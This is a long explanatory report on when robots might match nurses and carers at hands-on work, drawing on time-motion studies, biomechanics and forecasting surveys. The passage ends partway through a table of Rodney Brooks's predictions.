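# Forecasts of when robots will be able to do the physical work of nursing

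## The physical work of nursing and how to define human-level performance

Nursing is the care of people who are ill, injured, disabled or frail. It includes clinical judgement and record-keeping, as well as physical work such as turning a patient in bed, washing them, helping them to the toilet and putting a needle into a vein. Hands-on care is the work that a nurse or carer does on or with another person's body. In the United States, about 1.44 million people worked as nursing assistants in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations. Nearly three-quarters of the nursing assistants in its survey said they worked very close to other people, "near touching".

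Robots have worked in factories since the early 1960s. They succeeded there partly because engineers kept the surroundings orderly and people kept their distance, according to Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers*. Care work happens in disorderly surroundings and close to people. Forecasters disagree about when robots will be able to do this work, partly because they define "able" differently. It can mean one success in a laboratory or use in most nursing homes.

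In robotics, manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by gripping, pushing, inserting, folding and similar actions. Dexterity is skill at fine manipulation, especially of small, soft or moving things. A humanoid is a robot with a head, a torso and two arms, usually on two legs and sometimes on wheels. Whether a robot needs a human shape to provide care is an open question. The human hand has 27 bones and more than 30 muscles, but Sandra Liu, who built robot hands at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that the best robotic hand might not need to copy it.

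### One shift, task by task

The official US task list for nursing assistants has 33 entries, from lifting patients and emptying bedpans to restocking towels, but it doesn't include how long each task takes. To measure that, researchers follow staff through a shift and time everything they do. *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care* (Sumner, Chew and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 48 shifts of about twelve hours on three general wards in Singapore. It compared registered nurses, who are allowed to give out medicines and instruct junior staff, with enrolled nurses, who do most of the bathing, feeding and toileting.

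| Average minutes per shift | Registered, day | Enrolled, day | Registered, night | Enrolled, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toileting and changing pads | 12 | 57 | 33 | 103 |
| Bathing | 13 | 30 | 2 | 7 |
| Help with food and drink | 9 | 19 | 3 | 18 |
| Help with walking | 2 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Changing bedding | 4 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Taking vital signs | 5 | 33 | 17 | 82 |
| Other assessments and procedures | 46 | 85 | 41 | 87 |
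| Handling medicines | 88 | 11 | 96 | 4 |
| Taking and sending laboratory samples | 9 | 1 | 26 | 3 |
| Entering and reading records | 221 | 150 | 184 | 112 |

Toileting, bathing, feeding, walking and bed-making together take up about 17% of an enrolled nurse's recorded time by day, and about 5% of a registered nurse's. The enrolled-nurse figures come from only twelve shifts. Sumner and colleagues left out basic care assistants, so the wards' full load of washing and lifting is larger than the table shows.

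The same division of labour appears elsewhere. *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues, 2026) found that registered nurses in Italian hospitals spent 45% of their time on direct care, but only about 9% of that on hygiene, or a little over 4% of their total time. On the British wards in *Developing and implementing an integrated delirium prevention system of care*, healthcare assistants did most of the feeding, washing and dressing. A forecast about "nursing" therefore has to specify which job it covers. A robot that could give medicines and insert lines, but could not lift or wash anyone, could do much of a registered nurse's hands-on work but little of an assistant's.

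Physical work makes up a much larger share of the job in care homes. In *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots*, Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues (2021) timed staff at two Japanese nursing homes and found that four kinds of direct care took up about half of the working day. Help with meals took 20% of the time at one home and 27% at the other, while bathing and dressing took 13% and 10% respectively. Toileting took about 8% at each home, and moving residents between bed, chair and wheelchair took about 7%. Each carer helped someone move or use the toilet 30 to 40 times a day.

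Nurses dress wounds and set up intravenous lines less often than they move patients. Over seven hospital shifts, the nurses in *Measuring nurses' on-shift physical activity and sedentary time* dressed nine wounds and set up 14 intravenous lines or drips. They moved patients between bed, chair and trolley 20 times and repositioned them in bed 12 times. Fetching and carrying takes up nurses' time more regularly. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* cites an estimate that 10.5% of nursing time goes on transport, which includes taking patients to tests as well as bringing food and drugs.

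Averages don't show how fragmented the work is. *The work pattern of personal care workers in two Australian nursing homes* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2012) found that carers changed activity about once a minute, and that more than two-thirds of activities lasted less than a minute. The same task can also vary widely in length. In one set of records in *Time in Care for Older People Living in Nursing Homes*, showers took 18 minutes on average but ranged from 1 to 55 minutes. A machine that performs each task well but needs several minutes to prepare for the next would be poorly suited to this work.

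### What three tasks demand of the body

Moving a patient from the edge of the bed into a chair mostly takes strength and balance. Jordan, Luttmann and colleagues (2011), in *Characteristic values of the lumbar load of manual patient handling*, studied this move in a laboratory with force sensors under a bed and a chair, cameras, and a computer model of the spine. They recommended using 5.9 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 600 kilograms, as the value for compression of the carer's lowest spinal disc during the move. A robot must produce hand forces similar to the carer's and stay upright, although it does not risk a spinal injury.

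The same researchers also measured how the forces at a carer's hands changed while sitting a patient up on the edge of the bed and laying them down again. The carer first leaned on the patient's shoulder for support, then lifted the trunk with about 150 newtons. When the carer laid the patient down, the upward pull peaked at about 200 newtons, the weight of some 20 kilograms, as the patient's legs swung up and the carer still held the trunk. Less than half a second later, the carer was pushing sideways just as hard. An experienced carer played the patient and cooperated at least partly, so a limp or frightened person would be harder to move.

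It is difficult to calculate how much harder this is. Safety specialists in the United States often quote 35 pounds (16 kilograms) as the most of a patient's weight that one person should lift by hand. Galinsky and Lu point out in *Revisiting the Limits of the 35 Pound Limit* that the figure assumes ideal conditions, and that the equation behind it does not apply to combative or unpredictable patients, because the load can shift mid-lift.

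Hoists already do the lifting in many homes, but moving a patient still takes judgement. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* describes an 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who was moved from bed to wheelchair by mobile lift every day. When two carers rolled her from side to side to get the sling underneath her, her whole body tensed, she cried out, and she seemed to them to be fighting them. Whoever moves her has to notice this, judge whether it is pain or fear, and slow down, stop or try another way.

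Dressing a stiff arm takes far less force but more patience. Many people with dementia have paratonia, in which the muscles tighten by reflex when somebody else moves the limb. Estimates of its frequency range from 5% in mild cognitive impairment to 100% in advanced dementia, according to *A Randomized, Placebo Controlled Pilot Trial of Botulinum Toxin for Paratonic Rigidity*. *Passive movement therapy in patients with moderate to severe paratonia* reports a frequency of about 80% in one group of Dutch nursing-home residents with dementia. People with paratonia show more muscle activity when the limb is moved faster, as the experiments in *Neurophysiological correlates of passive movements are speed- and type-dependent* also showed.

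The carer moves the arm slowly, holding the sleeve open with one hand and guiding the wrist and elbow with the other. If the sleeve stops, cloth may have caught on a thumb or a muscle may have just tightened. Both feel like resistance, but the carer needs to free the cloth in the first case and wait in the second. Engineers often simplify this problem. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), for example, presents a two-armed method for tight sleeves that assumes the person's arm stays still, and acknowledges that this assumption may fail with elderly people.

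The third task, inserting a cannula, depends on touch. A cannula is a thin tube that stays in a vein so that staff can give fluids and drugs. The nurse feels for the vein with a fingertip to judge its size and depth. *Infrared Devices Versus Traditional Palpation Approach for Peripheral Intravenous Catheter Insertion* (Drugeon, Schults and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the key step and pools five trials of devices that use infrared light to show on the skin where the veins run. First attempts succeeded 42% of the time with the devices and 38% by touch alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trials varied a great deal and several hundred of the insertions were in patients with difficult veins, but the result suggests that seeing where a vein runs is not enough to make insertion reliable.

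Inserting a cannula is hard to describe, even for people who can do it. Ravik, Havnes and Bjørk (2017), in *Conditions Affecting the Performance of Peripheral Vein Cannulation during Hospital Placement*, filmed nursing students in Norway and compared the best with the worst. The best student inserted the cannula at 25 to 30 degrees, then lowered it to a few degrees to avoid piercing the far wall of the vein, and could feel in the fingers when it was deep enough. This student succeeded in four of five attempts. The worst student knew the rule about angles but described the work as "more like guessing" and failed all six attempts.

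A nurse inserting a needle into a vein feels only a small force in the fingers. *Variation of the Penetration Effort in an Artificial Tissue by Hypodermic Needles* reports a peak force of roughly 1.6 to 2.6 newtons, depending on the needle's width. *Decision Method of Optimal Needle Insertion Angle for Dorsal Hand Intravenous Robot* reports that the force builds as the needle advances and drops suddenly when it breaks through the wall of the vein. A sensor can detect that drop, so this part of the task may suit a specialised machine. A general-purpose robot would have to handle both 2 newtons on a needle and 200 newtons under a patient's back, a hundredfold difference, and respond to a flinch in either case.

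### Human level, and who is in control

In a forecast, human-level physical capability means doing a stated set of physical tasks as well, as safely and nearly as fast as a trained worker, in ordinary wards and homes, without remote help. This does not require perfection. Drugeon and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of first attempts to insert a cannula fail in adults, and a robot that matched this rate would be at human level for that task. The speed requirement is harder to meet than it looks. In *Hip Lift Transfer Assistive System for Reducing Burden on Caregiver's Waist*, carers took under three seconds on average to help a person up from a seat. A robot that finishes a task but hurts the person also falls short. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), the researchers measured how far up the arm the sleeve had gone and asked each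 person whether the force was appropriate and the process comfortable.

The condition about remote help matters because of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator typically watches through the robot's cameras and moves a pair of hand controls, and the robot's arms follow. In better systems, motors in the controls push back so the operator feels what the robot touches. Oussama Khatib of Stanford University, working from a ship near Corsica, used such a system to lift a delicate oil lamp out of a Roman wreck with a diving robot's soft fingers. Engineers use teleoperation both to do work and to record examples that a robot can later learn from.

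On video, a teleoperated robot can look exactly like an autonomous one, which chooses its own movements. Scientific American reported that a technician off-screen was guiding Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, when it caught a tennis ball in a 2024 recording. Such a clip shows that the robot's joints, motors and fingers were good enough for the task when a person did the seeing and deciding, but not that software could have done the same. A short clip can also leave out earlier failed attempts. To judge what the robot can do on its own, a viewer needs to know who was in control, how many attempts there were, and whether the robot had practised in that room with those objects.

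### Four events that a forecast can mean

"Robots will be able to do nursing work by 2040" could refer to any of four events:

1. First demonstration: a robot completes the task at least once, in a setting that its makers chose.
2. Reliable performance in unfamiliar settings: it completes the task again and again with people, rooms and objects that are new to it, without human help.
3. Approved and affordable use: regulators allow it, and hospitals or care homes can pay for it and do use it.
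4. Replacement of workers: an employer gives the same amount of care with fewer people.

A robot that works in a demonstration can fail because of a trivial change in its surroundings. When Scientific American visited Stanford's robotics centre, a dishwashing robot that had been working normally lost track of where to put the dishes because an unusually large number of people were watching it. Products that are approved and on sale can also go unused. Japanese companies sell powered suits that support a carer's back during lifting. In a survey of health facilities for the elderly that Kato and colleagues cite, about 60% were considering such equipment, 7.6% had introduced it, and more than half of the devices in place were not in effective use.

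Two forecasts of when robots will draw blood could differ by some twenty years and both be right, because one might count early prototypes and the other commercial machines used in hospitals. Research on prototypes began about two decades before 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the pre-analytical phase*. By January 2021, a Chinese model called MagicNurse had drawn blood from volunteers more than 3,000 times, with about 95% success on the first needle stick, according to *Intelligent blood collection robot*. Volunteers from the public are easier subjects than very sick patients with poor veins, however. By 2025, several companies had commercial models, and some leading Chinese hospitals were using them.

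Replacing nurses will take longer still, because drawing blood is only one of their tasks. Registered nurses on the Singapore wards spent 9 minutes of a day shift and 26 minutes of a night shift taking and sending laboratory samples. A robot that took over all of this work would save each nurse a little time, but hardly enough to eliminate a post. The same robot could replace people much sooner in a hospital that employs phlebotomists, who draw blood all day.

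## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms predict

No large group of forecasters appears to have predicted when a robot will be able to nurse. The nearest attempt is on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In *Will there be a robot caregiver that can take care …*, a user asked whether a robot would be able to look after someone over 80 without assistance by the end of 2040, and later explained that it should help "like a live-in-nurse". The user accidentally set the question to close in February 2024. Another user pointed out that many people over 80 need no carer, so somebody could argue that a robot vacuum cleaner in such a person's home met the conditions.

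Forecasters have predicted when machines will do easier work such as household chores, when they will do one part of infant care, and when they will reach the much harder goal of outperforming people at everything. Nursing falls somewhere among these in difficulty, and its exact place depends on the resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether a forecast came true.

### Chores and nappies on forecasting platforms

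Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, has several questions about robots. The one closest to nursing, *When will there be a robot available for sale …* (2024), is about a robot that can "reliably and safely change an infant human diaper unassisted". On questions about timing, forecasters assign probabilities to possible dates. The site shows a median, the date by which the group gives the event a 50% chance of happening, and a middle range from the 25% date to the 75% date.

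| Event | Source and date | Forecasters | Median | Middle range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO | Metaculus, November 2025 | 219 | March 2027 | April 2025 to January 2030 |
| US consumers can get Tesla's humanoid | Metaculus, October 2025 | 161 | May 2029 | July 2027 to June 2033 |
| Somebody develops a reliable and general household robot | Metaculus, November 2025 | 53 | August 2032 | April 2029 to June 2038 |
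| A robot that changes nappies is on sale | Metaculus, December 2024 | 17 | June 2040 | May 2033 to December 2060 |
| The same | Metaculus, November 2025 | 18 | July 2041 | not shown |

The LEGO range began in April 2025, which had already passed by November, so some of the forecasts behind it were probably out of date. The nappy question had only 17 or 18 forecasters, so one or two people could shift the median. The median date moved 13 months later between two readings taken 11 months apart, which might mean that forecasters saw no progress, or only that somebody changed their mind.

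Traders on Manifold bet on the question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*, whose author defined "reliable and general" in detail. The robot must find its way around a variety of homes and complete at least five chores from a list that covers cleaning, laundry, washing up, cooking, plants and pets. Its results must be at least as good as most people's, but it may take up to five times as long. It may fail at no more than 5% of chores, and any error that a person would have to fix counts as a failure. Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies must document all this in real homes.

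These conditions are lax for a robot that washes people, even though they are demanding for one that washes dishes. Kato and colleagues timed carers in Japan, who each helped someone move or use the toilet 30 to 40 times a day. A robot that failed at 5% of these tasks would need human help once or twice a day, possibly while holding a frail person. If robots worked at a fifth of human speed, a care home would also need about five of them to keep up with one carer.

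The criteria include no price limit, and one trader noted that the robot need not be on general sale. An expensive machine that a few households had used and liked could be enough. The bet is therefore about whether a robot can work reliably in unfamiliar settings, which could happen years before ordinary families or care homes could afford one.

Manifold traders lowered their estimate of the chance from 67% in January 2025 to 49% that December, even though companies kept releasing new videos. When Figure AI showed its Figure 03 humanoid, one trader thought it had almost all the required skills. Another replied that the company could have arranged the tasks, trained the robot specially for them and filmed several takes. Metaculus forecasters were more cautious, giving a 25% chance by the same deadline, April 2029.

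The nappy forecast is nearly nine years later than the household one, but the two differ in more than whether the robot has to touch a person. The nappy robot must be "available for sale to the general public", so it needs a price that families can pay and any approval required for handling babies. A hospital could use a capable robot well before that. However, adults are harder to change than babies, because carers often have to roll them from side to side, whereas a parent can lift a baby's hips with one hand. It is hard to say which of these differences has the larger effect, so the equivalent date for adult patients in hospital could be earlier or later than 2041.

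Metaculus forecasters have changed their estimate much faster on a fourth question, whether a commercially available, general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. They gave this a 45% chance in late 2025 and 74% by July 2026, when 112 people had answered. Their reasons for expecting a "yes" include research on learning from video, Chinese government support for robotics, and the many robots that already cost less than $20,000. They also include uncertainty about the resolution criteria, presumably because a lenient judge might accept a robot that learns very little from video. They list the need for human teleoperation when robots learn complex tasks as a reason against. The headline wording doesn't mention how often the robot succeeds or whether it is safe near people, so the rise is weak evidence about care, though it is good evidence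 that forecasters expect cheaper robots that are easier to train.

In another Manifold market, *Which peak human skills will smart robots have by 2026?*, traders in November 2025 gave a 68% chance that a humanoid would lift 80 kilograms by arm strength by the end of 2026. They gave only a 20% chance for "highly dexterous tasks" such as stitching, surgical work or assembling small parts. Few people had bet, but the odds suggest that robots will be strong enough for nursing before they are dexterous enough. Lifting a rigid 80-kilogram weight would not show that a robot could lift a patient, though, because a patient's body bends and may flinch.

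### What the expert panel has forecast

Volunteers on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, so the 18 people who forecast nappy-changing may be unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, instead puts each round of questions, called a wave, to a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which includes 339 experts. Members of the public also answer, as do superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction.

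The experts disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A panel median alone doesn't show either kind of variation.

The panel's best-known date, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), does not cover the physical work of nursing assistants. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. A system could meet this definition even if no robot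 could turn a patient in bed.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that most of the panel eventually agrees, the experts' overall chance of agreement by 2050 is very roughly 40% (80% × 50%). These forecasts cover only non-physical work.

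The Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate wave on robotics before Wave 8. Its posts on Waves 8 and 9 mention it as a recent wave but give none of its forecasts. The panel has also forecast the chance of a 2030 scenario called "rapid progress", in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Read literally, this would mean the same chance of robots being able to nurse by 2030, a far earlier date than any other group forecasts.

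However, the experts had been answering a different question. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), quoted the institute as asking what percentage of panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for events. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will end up near a borderline and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of a revolution so obvious that everyone will call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, although the first expert does not expect a revolution at all. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the same mistake, and the institute corrected both its report and its introduction to LEAP.

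Even with the description corrected, the 23% is not a forecast about robots, because panellists choose whichever scenario best fits the general level of AI progress. Many could reasonably choose "rapid" if AI could write prize-winning novels but robots still struggled to dress a patient.

A comment on the second post cites two forecasts that show how uncertain even simple household automation remains. An expert panel from 2020 and 2021 estimated that in ten years machines could take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, thought the technology for a general-purpose household humanoid was about a decade away.

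LEAP's experts have been too cautious about software. In late 2025, their median forecast for the top score on a test of difficult programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That meant solving only five of 15 problems, but the institute had found earlier underestimates on other tests too. These results might be a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does. It is less clear that they justify earlier dates for robots, since the odds of a household robot on Manifold fell during the same year.

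### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, covers physical work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Few respondents were specialists in forecasting, and their answers are now three years old.

One group of 1,714 people forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answers gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On another question, 774 people forecast "full automation of labor", the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for that was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50%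 chance by 2116.

Both questions were about feasibility. Respondents had to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines and exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. A patient's preference for a human carer would therefore not delay either date.

Nursing is an occupation made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to nurse. The survey's forecast dates for machines beating people at every task and at every occupation should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

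Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that it may be a framing effect from the wording, or that respondents see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they are. They also point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before estimating when all labour would be automated, respondents did the same for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) and then thought of a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

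That last step probably explains part of the gap. People who have just pictured the job that is hardest to automate will tend to give a late date for all jobs, whereas the phrase "every task" may make them think of typical tasks. A more substantial argument for a gap is that workers also have to switch between tasks. But deciding what to do next is itself a task, and it is hard to see why automating it should take another 69 years.

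The form of the question changed the answers too. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance of it happening within a fixed number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second.

The job forecast has also been unstable. Its 50% date was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, while the task forecast's dates were 2061, 2060 and 2047. Within the job questions, the dates for surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants, whose jobs all involve physical work, were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

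The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. Respondents gave 33 of them, including folding laundry, at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make it work in under a year if it chose to. That standard is close to a first demonstration and well short of a robot that can do the task in any ward.

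### How thousands of answers become one date

No respondent had to name 2047 or 2116. Grace and colleagues calculated these dates from sets of three answers. For high-level machine intelligence, the median answers in the form that fixed the probabilities were a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. The researchers first fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a formula called the gamma distribution. They then averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the event happens by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for n people, the group's probability is

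F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some event happening by 2050 at 95%, 55% and 0%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2050, even though two think the event is more likely than not to happen by then and the third thinks that is impossible.

Averaging the years instead would be worse, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

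Fitting the curves also introduces errors, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot always pass through three points. Adamczewski found one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve showed 99.98%. However, using curves that match every answer exactly barely changes the group's result, so the gamma distribution does not explain why the two dates are so far apart.

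The gap between tasks and jobs already appears in the raw answers. When respondents gave a year for a 50% chance of automation, the median was 20 years away for all tasks and 70 years away for all jobs. The middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years for tasks and from 20 to 200 years for jobs. When respondents gave probabilities instead, the median was 50% for automating all tasks within 40 years and 10% for automating all jobs within 50 years.

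Adamczewski also found that opinion about jobs was polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of people put the chance of full automation near zero, and another put it near 100%. The year 2116 is roughly when the average of the two groups' estimates passes 50%, and it represents neither group's view well. The average then rises so slowly that, by Adamczewski's calculation, it does not reach 80% until 2843.

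As an alternative, Adamczewski combined the task and job answers and used the median probability for each year instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Experts still disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Adamczewski had little confidence that the median was better than the average, and only moderate confidence that combining the two questions was right. A defensible change of method can therefore move the 50% date by decades.

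### Where nursing falls among these dates

Forecasts for household chores give a rough earliest date for hands-on care. A general robot that cannot reliably clean a kitchen is unlikely to be able to wash and dress a frail person, so most people who accept the Metaculus median should expect human-level hands-on care after August 2032. That date does not limit machines built for a single task, such as drawing blood, because they don't need the skills for household chores.

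The late limit comes from the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, including those in nursing. Anyone who expects machines to meet that definition by 2047 must expect them to be able to nurse by then. They should probably expect it earlier, because the definition requires machines to be better and cheaper than people, while a robot at human level only has to match them. The nappy forecast of 2041 falls between the two limits, but it comes from a small group and could easily have been different.

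This range of 2032 to 2047 combines forecasts from people who might not agree with one another. LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median date for non-physical work alone, and that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Any of them who thinks physical work is harder should expect nursing to take longer. The answers about jobs in the 2023 survey are also consistent with a date in the next century. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who write about AI, have made individual forecasts that are more specific about physical work, but none of the larger groups has settled the question.

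### Sales estimates from banks and market researchers

Banks and market-research firms have published many forecasts of humanoid robot sales. They have a commercial interest in the subject, since banks want investors' business and research firms sell reports. Their figures also differ greatly. *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026) gives UBS analysts' forecast of demand for 30,000 humanoids in 2026. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026) reports that Bank of America expected shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Only a year earlier, the main scenario in RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) was just over 40,000 in 2032.

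The estimates differ more over longer periods. The research firm Berg Insight expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to reach 26 million by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids to be in use by 2060, 62% of them in homes.

Forecasters who aren't selling robots can be as optimistic as those who are. In October 2025, 23 people on Metaculus expected buyers to acquire 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. That is more than the roughly 2.4 million humanoids of every kind that would ship from 2026 through 2030 if shipments grew steadily between Bank of America's figures for those two years. The Metaculus forecast is also hard to reconcile with the site's median date of August 2032 for a reliable household robot, unless millions of people buy robots that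 do not yet work reliably.

That is possible, because sales do not depend on human-level skill. Bank of America's analysts argue that labour shortages will make humanoids attractive before they fully match human ability. Lichtenberg cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that 72% of installed humanoids will be in warehousing, car-making and other manufacturing by 2027, so even very large early sales would be little evidence that a robot could wash a patient. Lichtenberg expects household humanoids only in the 2040s, years after Metaculus forecasters expect somebody to have built a reliable one.

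## Why forecasts for physical work have been later than forecasts for language

Many recent forecasters treat physical work as slower to automate than other work. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI, for example, leaves out physical work. AI researchers expected something different ten years ago, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

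In May and June 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. This was the first edition of the survey that later gave the dates 2047 and 2116. Respondents forecast when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, with 24 to 52 people answering for each. Their combined forecast put folding laundry third-earliest, after the video game Angry Birds and poker, and before translation, school essays and simple programming.

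The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%. The third column shows the verdict of Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, who checked all 32 tasks.

| Task | 2016 forecast | Done by February 2023? | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 | No | Probably not done |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | No | Probably not done |
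| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | No | Forecast year not reached |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | Not scored | Forecast year not reached |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | No | Done |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Yes | Done |
| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2026 | No | Done |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | No | Done |
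| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | No | Largely done |

Laundry was the clearest miss. According to Levermore, the median answers gave it a 50% chance within five and a half years and a 90% chance within ten, a period that ended in mid-2026. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began building humanoids in 1992 and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, wrote that the grasping in humanoid companies' videos was still "painfully slow". If that description is fair, no robot was close to a shop worker's speed. LEGO looks late too, since Metaculus forecasters in November 2025 did not expect a machine to match even a kindergartner until March 2027.

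The forecasts for everyday language were fairly good. AI learned to write simple programs and school essays a little sooner than researchers expected, and to translate about when they expected. The forecasts for mathematics were far too late. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) mentions that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results that month. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). Systems that can solve problems like these can presumably handle a student mathematics competition, 24 years earlier than forecast.

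Levermore also gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. If p is the probability that somebody gave to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score over n events is

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and Levermore counted ten. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would be done first.

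Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in robotics and games. The evidence on robotics was thin, because only three of the 32 tasks needed a robot's body, and of those only laundry had reached its 50% date. The late games, such as Angry Birds, were played entirely on a screen. Angry Birds may have been late because no well-funded laboratory cared enough to try it. That explanation is less plausible for laundry, since many households would pay for a robot that folds it.

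Alexander noted in *Through a glass darkly* (2023) that when the survey team repeated its questions in 2022, respondents often gave future dates for things AI had already done. Respondents had also become more cautious in general, giving later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared.

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the answers changed unevenly. Among respondents who gave years rather than probabilities, the date for writing a bestselling novel moved about six years earlier. The dates for laundry, LEGO and truck driving changed by less than a year, which could easily be chance. But the date for surgeons also moved about six years earlier, and the date for the running race moved three and a half years earlier, so the large changes were not limited to language tasks.

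Respondents to the 2023 survey also expected some intellectual tasks to take longer than almost all the physical ones. They dated six tasks more than ten years away, and only one of these, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, was physical. The other five were intellectual, including writing a machine-learning paper and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could do publishable mathematics. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, put the bestseller at about 2030, which implies about 2050 for the mathematics.

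Machine-learning researchers never consistently expected physical work to take longer to automate than language work, and they wrongly expected some of it to be automated early. The belief that physical work will take longer is easier to find among people who build robots.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, Brooks predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. In the summer of 2026, Brooks scored several of them before their dates arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

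| Prediction made in 2018 | Earliest date | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
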